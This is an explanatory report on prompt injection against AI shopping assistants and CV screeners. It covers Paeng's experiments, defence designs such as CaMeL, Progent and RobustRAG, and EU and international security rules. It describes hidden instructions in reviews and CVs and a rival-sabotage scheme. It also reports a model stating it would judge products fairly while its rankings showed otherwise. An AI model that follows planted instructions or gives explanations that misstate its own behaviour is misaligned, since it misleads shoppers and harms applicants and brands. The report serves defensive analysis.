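A model can resist a planted instruction and still give a distorted recommendation. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave seven models the same 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. The target was a pair from Edifier, a little-known brand with four documents in the collection. Paeng altered one of the four, a blog review, and counted how often the Edifier pair reached the top two over 50 or 100 trials.

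| Model | Original documents | Planted instruction added | Persuasive wording, no instruction | Instruction, persuasion and padding together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini favour the earbuds more, but made the two larger Claude models favour them much less. Three newer GPT models also promoted the earbuds when Paeng added the instruction and lengthened the review. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 24% to 82%.

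Losing one favourable review could explain part of the fall in recommendations, so Paeng replaced the altered review with one for an unrelated brand. Opus then recommended the earbuds in 28% of trials, compared with 8% when the planted instruction was present. The instruction therefore reduced recommendations more than removing the review did, even though the brand's other three documents had not changed. The evidence for this effect is weaker for Sonnet, which recommended the earbuds in 8% of trials whether the review was missing or contained the instruction. Sonnet may have ignored the altered review.

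The effect also varied between brands. Adding the instruction, persuasion and padding together to an Apple document reduced Opus's recommendations of Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. The equivalent fall for Samsung, from 34% to 20%, could be chance. Edifier's rate did not change significantly when the instruction was in an Apple document, so the model was not discounting the whole collection. Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the brand concerned, but says that a cruder reaction to words associated with the brand would produce the same results. The experiment covered one product category and gave the model the documents directly instead of having it search for them.

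Telling the models how to behave only partly helped. When instructed to judge the earbuds on specifications such as battery life, Opus recommended them in 36% of trials, up from 8% but still well below the original 54%. In another version, Paeng had Opus check every document for injections before answering. Opus found the planted instruction every time, and in 96% of trials it said it would judge the products on their merits. Yet it recommended the earbuds in 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about clean documents.

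### How a rival could exploit the paradox

A dishonest seller could plant an instruction that appears to favour a competitor, hoping that the assistant will respond by recommending other brands. The altered document in Paeng's experiment was a blog review, so the saboteur might not need access to the victim's website. A glowing review of the rival's blood-pressure monitor with a hidden instruction could be enough if the assistant retrieves the page. The victim would find nothing wrong with its own pages, and the assistant would give no warning. In the experiment, the Claude models put other brands in the top two without ever openly refusing to recommend the earbuds.

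Paeng presents this as a technical possibility and has not tested it on a live service. It would also be a gamble, since the same text helps the victim with other models. Take the 46-point loss with Opus and the 23-point gain with GPT-4o-mini as typical, and let *p* be the share of shoppers whose assistant behaves like Opus. The sabotage hurts the rival overall only if

46*p* > 23(1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above one third. A saboteur who knew which assistant most customers used could make a better bet.

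An assistant can avoid punishing innocent brands by removing planted text and judging what remains, but then a seller who planted the text loses nothing by trying. Penalising the brand would deter that seller, but it would also let attackers frame other brands, because an assistant usually cannot tell who wrote the page. Removing the text seems the better choice, with penalties left to people who can investigate.

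### Separating instructions from outside content by design

A language model has no internal barrier between instructions and data, so some designers build one around it. In the Dual-LLM design, one model plans the work and controls the tools but never reads outside text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL builds on this by having ordinary software carry out the plan, label each piece of data with its origin and check the labels before any action. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks labels, while Progent checks every use of a tool against a list of permissions. These designs share an old principle of computer security that a program which has read untrusted data should not be able to authorise a sensitive action.

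Narisetty and colleagues compare the published results, many of them from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, versus 84% for an undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended system. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and can run in front of an existing agent without a rebuild.

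Most of these figures come from tests with fixed attacks, which also made filters look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one hand-written attack pattern and did not test stronger, automatically optimised attacks.

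The labels also have to be right from the start. These systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if the user pastes in a stranger's text, they label that as trusted too. A "Summarize with AI" link can cause the same mistake. The deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

Separation does much less to protect recommendations. It can prevent a planted page from making a shopping assistant buy something or send the user's address to a stranger, but an assistant that searches the web could not recommend anything if untrusted text were not allowed to affect its recommendations.

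CV screening can use separation more fully. An employer could have one model read the CV and return only fixed fields, such as years of experience and a yes or no for each required qualification, then calculate the score with an ordinary formula. A field that accepts only a number from 0 to 40 cannot carry a hidden command, though it can still hold a false number, which the recruiter can ask about at the interview. The score would omit anything the fields don't cover, including an unusual career that a person might have valued.

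### Cross-checking sources

A system that has to use pages written by strangers can still avoid depending on any one of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved pages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A corrupted page can then affect only its own group's answer. This resembles the vote among many recommenders that protects against fake ratings, and it also allows a proof of robustness.

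Suppose an assistant retrieves ten pages, reads each one separately and gets seven votes for monitor A, two for B and one for C. In the worst case, each page the attacker corrupts changes a vote for A into a vote for B.

| Corrupted pages | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

Each corrupted page reduces A's lead by two votes. If *n*₁ is the winner's vote count and *n*₂ the runner-up's, the winner is therefore safe from *c* corrupted pages as long as

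*c* < (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

For a 7–2–1 vote, (7 − 2) / 2 = 2.5, so the guarantee covers up to two corrupt pages, meaning A would also have won if those pages had been clean. This holds whatever the corrupt pages contain, even if the attacker knows how the system works. The assistant doesn't need to identify which pages are honest.

However, the proof covers at most two corrupted pages, and a single seller can publish more than that. The insider who invented the Apollo-9 wristband published 13 articles, enough to fill all ten places if a search returned them.

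Counting publishers instead of pages would help. Suppose five of A's seven pages come from one publisher and the other two from different ones, while the three pages for B and C each come from a separate publisher. With one vote per publisher, A leads B by only 3–2. By the same formula, the guarantee now covers no corrupted publishers, which reflects the evidence more accurately. The assistant would still have to detect when apparently unrelated sites share an owner, which sellers have good reason to conceal.

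Reading ten pages separately takes ten model calls instead of one, plus another step to combine the answers. It also makes comparisons harder, because the accuracy figures for two monitors may be on different pages. Reading pages in larger groups makes comparisons easier but weakens the guarantee against corrupted pages. If five groups of two pages vote 4–1, the result is safe from one corrupted page but not from two. Free-text answers are also hard to combine, because two answers may describe the same product in different words.

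*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses overlapping groups instead. By default, it retrieves eight texts and samples groups of three. One corrupted text would appear in 21 of the 56 possible groups (38%), and two would affect 36 of them (64%). Robust averaging generally needs most of its inputs to be clean, so a second corrupted text could matter a great deal. The default test poisons one of the eight texts (20%, rounded down).

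Even a perfect certificate proves only that the answer is stable. If seven honest reviewers have all copied the same mistaken test result, the certified answer will be wrong. Product questions may also rarely produce such a clear winner. A 4–3–3 split among honest reviewers would carry no guarantee, even with nothing wrong with the pages.

### Limiting what an output can do

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from systems with nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

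That filter's task was easier than judging a recommendation. The developer of a system that holds a password knows exactly what must not appear in the output, but nobody can list every biased recommendation in advance.

A platform can check the parts of a recommendation that do have a right answer. A shop's assistant could recommend only products in the shop's catalogue, which would have excluded the Apollo-9. An AI search service could display a customer-service number only if it matched the company's own records, which would stop most fake numbers however many forum posts repeated them. Someone has to maintain these lists, and small or new companies may be missing from them. The checks also don't prevent a real monitor from being ranked first because of invented praise.

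An employer or lender that automates decisions can limit how much the risky part of the input counts. If free text can add no more than 5 points to a 100-point score, a successful injection in that text can raise the score by at most 5 points, however it is worded. The same limit applies to honest applicants whose strengths appear only in the free text.

### Human review

Human judgement is often the last safeguard, and it has the least evidence behind it. Studies of these attacks usually measure the model's output but not what a shopper or recruiter does with it, so they don't show how often people catch a manipulated recommendation. Microsoft warns that users don't always check AI advice as carefully as they would a stranger's, but gives no figure.

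Indirect evidence suggests that people may miss this kind of manipulation. Hundreds of expert reviewers for the 2026 machine-learning conference failed to notice that their chatbots had followed hidden instructions. In the hiring study by Mu and colleagues, even experienced assessors disagreed about most candidates, so a recruiter who disagrees with the model may assume it is just a difference of opinion.

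Microsoft advises users who doubt a recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. This can expose a weak source, but the explanation may not match what produced the ranking. In Paeng's experiment, Opus wrote that it would judge the earbuds fairly but then almost never recommended them.

Reviewers need evidence unaffected by the manipulation, such as the original CV displayed as an image or a product test that the assistant did not select. They also need to see some of what the system rejected. A recruiter with 400 applications might read the top 30 and a random 20 of the other 370. If a manipulated CV pushes another applicant down to 31st, that applicant's CV has only about a 5% chance of being read. Checking a sample can therefore reveal a widespread fault, but it is unlikely to help a particular applicant.

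An organisation can at least measure how often its own reviewers catch manipulation. An employer could add 50 invented CVs with known manipulations to the recruiters' normal work and count how many they catch. If they caught 30, the true rate would probably lie between 46% and 72%. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than assuming that reviewers will notice. The employer would have to keep the invented applicants out of the real ranking so that they don't take interviews from real applicants.

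## What does European law require for the security of automated decisions?

European law makes the provider, the company that develops or markets an automated decision system, mainly responsible for the system's security. This is because job applicants, for example, cannot inspect the software that scores their CVs, and a small employer that buys such software can rarely test it well. The central rule is Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 for CV sorting and credit scoring. The technical standard for meeting it is still a draft. Until the rule applies, people who face an automated decision depend mostly on data-protection law.

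### What Article 15(5) asks of a provider

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which tampers with ready-made components that go into training, such as a downloaded model
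- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from the system
- model flaws

The list does not name prompt injection, but it does include inputs designed to cause a mistake, and an instruction hidden in a CV is clearly one.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply. The more sensible reading is that permission to submit a CV does not include permission to change how the software scores it, though one could argue that nothing in a CV is unauthorised if the applicant was allowed to upload it. The borrower who moves $3,000 of debt just before the reporting date is a more doubtful case, because the lender's formula works as designed and there may be no weakness to exploit. A clinic that lays a ruler beside a harmless mole to get a cancer diagnosis is using its own system, so it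 is not a third party. No court has settled these questions because the rule does not yet apply.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act regulates the system's maker (the "provider") and sets no penalty for the applicant who hides text. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 5 bans some AI systems that manipulate people, but it does not cover people who manipulate AI systems.

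### Which decisions are high-risk, and which recommendations are not

A system's risk class depends on its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV sorting, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

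| System | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that sorts CVs or scores candidates | Yes | Annex III, employment |
| Software that targets job advertisements at particular people | Yes | Annex III, employment |
| Credit score for a person | Yes | Annex III, essential services |
| Credit score for a company | No | Annex III covers only natural persons here |
| Detection of payment fraud | No | Annex III exempts it from the credit category |
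| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | Annex I |
| Assistant that recommends a blood-pressure monitor | No | Not a listed use |
| Chatbot that reviews a scientific paper | No | Not a listed use |

Recommendations are therefore mostly outside Article 15(5). The insider who got two assistants to recommend the invented Apollo-9 wristband would not have attacked a high-risk system under this law. Targeted job advertisements are the main exception, because the system determines who hears about a vacancy.

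Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a common format. A CV scorer would probably not qualify, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider must still document this assessment and register the system, but has to enter less information in the EU's public database.

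Providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an independent assessor. A company that sells a CV screener can therefore declare that the screener resists manipulation without an outsider testing it first, although the authorities can investigate later.

Many employers will ask a general chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying special software. An employer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with all the provider's duties. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the original provider to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put this in its terms of use, and the employer would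 then be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including adversarial testing and protecting the model itself. These duties concern large-scale risks and would not cover a single biased product recommendation.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisors.

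Medical devices may also end up with fewer duties under the AI Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where existing product laws already protect people equally well, and may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, in those cases.

Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of a CV screener before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems used by private employers and lenders.

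This could harm security, because a provider that discovers a weakness in an exempt screener may avoid a thorough redesign that would bring the product under the full rules. But providers often replace the language models inside their products, and a new model might count as a significant change. Regulation 2026/1744 gives no examples of significant changes, so this will probably be one of the first points of dispute.

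### How a harmonised standard works

Article 15(5) sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, and their experts draft it. For AI, the drafters are a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

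The citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission explains as a shift in the burden of proof. The authorities must then show that the system breaks the law, instead of the provider having to show that it complies. The Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard, or the part of it that the provider followed, covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

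Following a standard is voluntary. A provider may meet Article 15(5) another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

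The European standards bodies have completed one standard for the AI Act so far, EN 18286. It describes a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October. European Parliament Research lists it as the only harmonised standard for the Act, with all others still in development.

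EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Following the standard does little to show whether a particular system resists attack, so a provider still has to show separately that its CV screener meets Article 15(5).

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026) is meant for Article 15(5). It applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems may also use it. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security, such as passwords and servers, to other standards.

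Its main clauses cover the provider's work from describing the system to documenting the results. The examples in the last column are for a CV screener and do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Example for a CV screener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Overall framework: how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate, and what outcomes the provider must reach | A list that pairs each known attack with a defence |
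| 6 | Circumstances: context, assets to protect, conditions of use | Strangers upload PDF files, and the assets include the model, its instructions and the applicant database |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in the system | The model reads text that recruiters cannot see |
| 8 | Threats: what could exploit those weaknesses | An applicant hides a false notice that the job's requirements have changed |
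| 9 | Risks: which ones matter and which the provider accepts | About 1% of CVs contain hidden text, and each could displace an honest applicant |
| 10 | Measures against each type of attack | Comparing the visible page with the extracted text |
| 11 | Testing and acceptance criteria | Attacks by testers who know how the comparison works |
| 12 | Documentation, including instructions for the deployer | A warning not to reject flagged applicants automatically |

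The order is sensible because it makes the provider describe the attacker before choosing a defence. A screener that receives files from strangers needs different protection from one that reads forms filled in by the employer's staff.

Clause 10 goes through the five kinds of attack in Article 15(5), and for each one it has a heading for every step that the Article names. For hidden text in CVs, the steps might look like this:

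- Prevent: read the text from an image of the page, so that invisible words never reach the model.
- Detect: compare the image with the text in the file, and flag differences.
- Respond: send flagged CVs to a recruiter.
- Resolve: correct the fault that let the text through, and score the affected applicants again.
- Control: cap the number of points that free text can add, so that an attack nobody noticed has a limited effect.

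The last step is a control, which CEN-CENELEC defines as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of attacks over time. This definition implies that some attacks will succeed.

Clause 10 ends with a separate section on threats to generative AI, including large language models. The section is not divided into the five steps and is less than two pages long, although language models now do much of the CV screening.

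The draft's definitions determine which attacks a provider has to consider. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection much as security researchers do, but uses "data poisoning" more broadly than most of them, to include data that a finished system retrieves while answering. By that definition, a web page planted for a hiring assistant to find would be data poisoning, even though no model was trained on it. An adversarial example must be a small change to an input that causes a large and unwanted change in behaviour, so a CV with an entirely invented career would hardly fit the definition.

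### Testing and acceptance

Clause 11 has headings for what should trigger a new test during a system's life, for testing resistance to poisoning, and for adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red-teaming, where people play the attacker. One heading under adversarial testing concerns assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can determine the result, as the gap between the results of fixed and adaptive attacks on language-model defences showed.

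An acceptance criterion is the result a system must achieve to pass. Suppose a provider promises that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. To support that with 95% confidence, it would need to try 299 attacks and have them all fail, because if 1% of attacks succeeded, the chance of 299 failures in a row would be about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). This holds only if the attacks tried are a fair sample of those the system will face, so 299 failed attacks from a fixed list would be weak evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts to the system's defences.

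CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. Most providers will assess their own compliance, so the most important thing to look for in the final text is whether any of these criteria are as firm as a numerical threshold.

### Four principles, and how much they leave to the provider

Four principles govern how to read the draft:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and can also apply to others.
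2. It deals with security risks specific to AI and does not replace rules on ordinary cybersecurity, data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
3. AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally available for every type of system. Where a provider cannot reasonably use one, it may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.
4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The aim is an appropriate level of resilience, with no guarantee against every attack.

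The fourth principle is realistic because many published defences have failed against adaptive attackers. A standard that required complete resistance to prompt injection would in effect ban the use of language models in hiring and lending.

The third is reasonable too, but it gives providers a lot of discretion. A company could decide that robust testing isn't feasible, use a cheap filter and write a justification that nobody reads until something goes wrong. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities ask for the documentation.

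### Where the draft stands

The national members of CEN and CENELEC began the enquiry, their formal review of the draft standard *prEN 18282*, on 7 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In October, European Parliament Research still listed it as in development, so providers had no final text at the start of December.

A standard normally goes from the enquiry to a second, formal vote. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that AI Act standards due in late 2026 could skip that vote if the enquiry went well.

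After the standard is published, the Commission still has to review and cite it. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If *prEN 18282* is published on time and takes as long, it would be cited in April 2027, less than eight months before the duties begin. The citation could easily come later, given the deadlines missed so far.

The process has also drawn criticism from inside the EU. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. The complaint concerns substance as well as procedure, because experts in JTC 21 are in practice deciding how much protection Article 15(5) will give.

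### The Cyber Resilience Act

Some AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product.

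Regulation 2026/1744 added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act so that companies do not have to prove the same thing twice. Under this paragraph, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One of those conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Ordinary good practice, such as encryption and timely updates, would therefore not be enough for a screener that follows instructions in hidden text.

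The link will also not cover many of these systems. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote services they need to work, but generally not software that customers use only through a website, such as many CV screeners. It also excludes medical devices, because they have their own law.

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026.

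### Recommender systems on very large platforms

The Digital Services Act is the most relevant law for recommendations. It has special rules for online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

Article 34 of that Act requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create for society. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems and how "intentional manipulation of their service", including through fake accounts and automated activity, affects those risks. This description fits a fake-profile attack quite well. Under Article 35 they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender, and under Article 37 they must pay for an independent audit every year.

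Thousands of fake ratings for ineffective health products might create a risk to society under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which covers harm to public health and consumer protection. A seller who pushes one blood-pressure monitor up a ranking would be unlikely to create such a risk. The platform has to manage the overall risk, but the Act does not give individual shoppers a right to an unmanipulated list.

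An outside auditor examines very large platforms every year, although their recommender systems face no rule as specific as Article 15(5). CV screeners will be subject to that rule, but most will have no outside check before they are sold.

AI assistants can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. If an assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine, Regulation 2026/1744 makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the AI Act against its provider. The platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act are then the starting point for examining the assistant. A shopping assistant would therefore get some scrutiny inside a very large marketplace but much less on a small shop's website.

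### What people can do about a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to loans and job applications. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

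In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Companies had previously argued that a score is not a decision if someone else acts on it. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who reads only the 30 CVs that software ranked highest, since the software has in effect rejected everyone else. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a copy of the formula is not enough.

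These rights help when the false data is about the person who complains, as with the borrower whose name a thief used to apply for a credit card.

The GDPR also imposes a general security duty in Article 32, which requires organisations to protect the integrity and resilience of systems that process personal data, in proportion to the risk. Until December 2027, this is the closest equivalent to Article 15(5) of the AI Act that applies to a CV screener. Regulators have mostly used Article 32 against data breaches, and extending it to a screener that an applicant can fool would require some argument.

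The applicant in 31st place is much harder to help. That person's data and score are correct. The tampering is in someone else's CV, which the applicant has no right to see. Article 86 of the AI Act will add a separate right to an explanation of high-risk decisions, but it covers the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. An honest explanation would describe the applicant's own qualifications, not the hidden text in the CV ranked above.

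## What do standards and rules outside the EU AI Act provide?

An organisation can use other security frameworks to protect an automated decision while the EU's standard, prEN 18282, is unfinished. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers 25 of them in its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from September 2026, which matches 51 weaknesses of generative AI to the frameworks' security measures.

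Some of these documents are catalogues that name and classify attacks, and others are baselines that set out what organisations should do. Neither kind is law. The rules that bind companies cover particular fields, such as medical devices, or particular conduct, such as buying fake reviews.

### Catalogues of attacks

The US standards agency NIST numbers each kind of attack in its taxonomy, so that a lender and its software supplier can be sure they mean the same thing by, for example, indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). NIST (2025) lists recommending fraudulent products and spreading targeted misinformation among the things an attacker could do with an injection. It also describes defences and acknowledges that none of them stops every technique. NIST makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use, so a lender can learn from the taxonomy what to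 test for but has to decide for itself which results are good enough.

The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions such as sending email. NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", which affects searches for the draft.

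MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public database of techniques for attacking AI. It includes case studies of real incidents, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important risks of applications built on language models. The latest edition, from 2025, ranks prompt injection first and also includes poisoned data and misinformation, though OWASP treats misinformation mainly as a result of the model's own mistakes.

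### Baselines for organisations

The most concrete baseline is EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It builds on a UK government code of practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. ISO and IEC have published their own guidance, ISO/IEC 27090 (2026), and NIST is working on a cybersecurity profile and control overlays. None of these documents binds a private company by itself.

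| Document | Who should use it | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers against manipulated outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and whoever controls the data | In force as a voluntary standard since December 2025 | A requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, with supporting duties |
| UK code of practice | The same groups | Voluntary code from January 2025 | An earlier version of the same principles |
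| ISO/IEC 27090 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Published on 14 October 2026 | Advice on detecting and reducing poisoning, evasion and prompt injection |
| NIST cybersecurity profile | Organisations managing cyber risks from AI | Preliminary draft from December 2025, with comments under review | Security of AI systems as one of three subjects |
| NIST control overlays | Users and developers of AI | In development, with an outline for predictive AI from January 2026 | Planned sets of security measures for each type of system |

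The UK code led first to a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 provisions, which ETSI (2025) published in April 2025, and then to the European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December. techUK reported in January 2026 that the UK government would update its code to match the standard.

EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a company that follows it gets no presumption that it has met Article 15(5). Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. National standards bodies had to adopt the standard by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. It applies to both shopping assistants and CV screeners, because ETSI's definition of an AI system includes any that generates "recommendations or decisions".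 ETSI also plans a report on applying the standard to generative AI, which will cover misinformation, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026).

ISO/IEC 27090 gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent guide, notes that the standard covers attacks that concern a system's owner, not dangers that AI poses to users or third parties. This could be a weakness in hiring, where much of the harm from an attack falls on other applicants.

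NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is still a preliminary draft. It arranges advice on AI under the headings of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. Only the first concerns tampering with a decision, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* highlights the examples of power grids and customer service. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project's website, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

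The overlays could be more useful to lenders because each one will adapt a general list of security measures to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers. According to a copy of the project's website on Longterm Wiki, NIST released an annotated outline on 8 January 2026 for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. Predictive AI would include credit-scoring models.

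### From a requirement to evidence

Provision 5.1.2-2 of ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". For a CV screener, the developer is normally the software supplier and the operator is the employer. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes through specially crafted inputs, so hidden text in a CV counts as one.

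The provision sets no test and no maximum success rate. A supplier or employer would have to build its case from the standard's other provisions, some of which are requirements ("shall") and others only recommendations ("should").

| Provision | Force | Possible evidence for a CV screener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyse threats and manage risks | Required | A threat model in which an applicant hides text in a PDF |
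| Check and clean inputs | Required | The software that compares the visible page with the extracted text |
| Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Required of the developer | The model and scoring instructions in use on any given day |
| Test before release and before deployment | Required | One report from the supplier and one from the employer |
| Use independent security testers | Recommended | A report from an outside firm |
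| Log system and user actions | Required of the operator | Each CV's score and what the recruiter did with it |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies | Recommended | A monthly count of flagged CVs |
| Test again after a major update | Recommended | A new report on the updated screener |

Most of the evidence that would convince a sceptic is only recommended, not required. A supplier could meet the testing requirement by having its own staff try ten hidden texts on the screener. Even if all ten failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

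ETSI is also loose about which attacks a threat model should cover. It recommends addressing data poisoning and two kinds of privacy attack. It mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in its provisions. A supplier that copied ETSI's examples into its threat model would miss indirect prompt injection, the attack that a CV screener is most likely to face.

Logs can meet the requirement and still be useless to investigators, for example if they record a CV's score and extracted text but not the original PDF.

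If the employer relies on recruiters to catch what the software misses, ETSI requires the employer or supplier to verify the technical measures that support this oversight. Results from a test with planted CVs would be suitable evidence.

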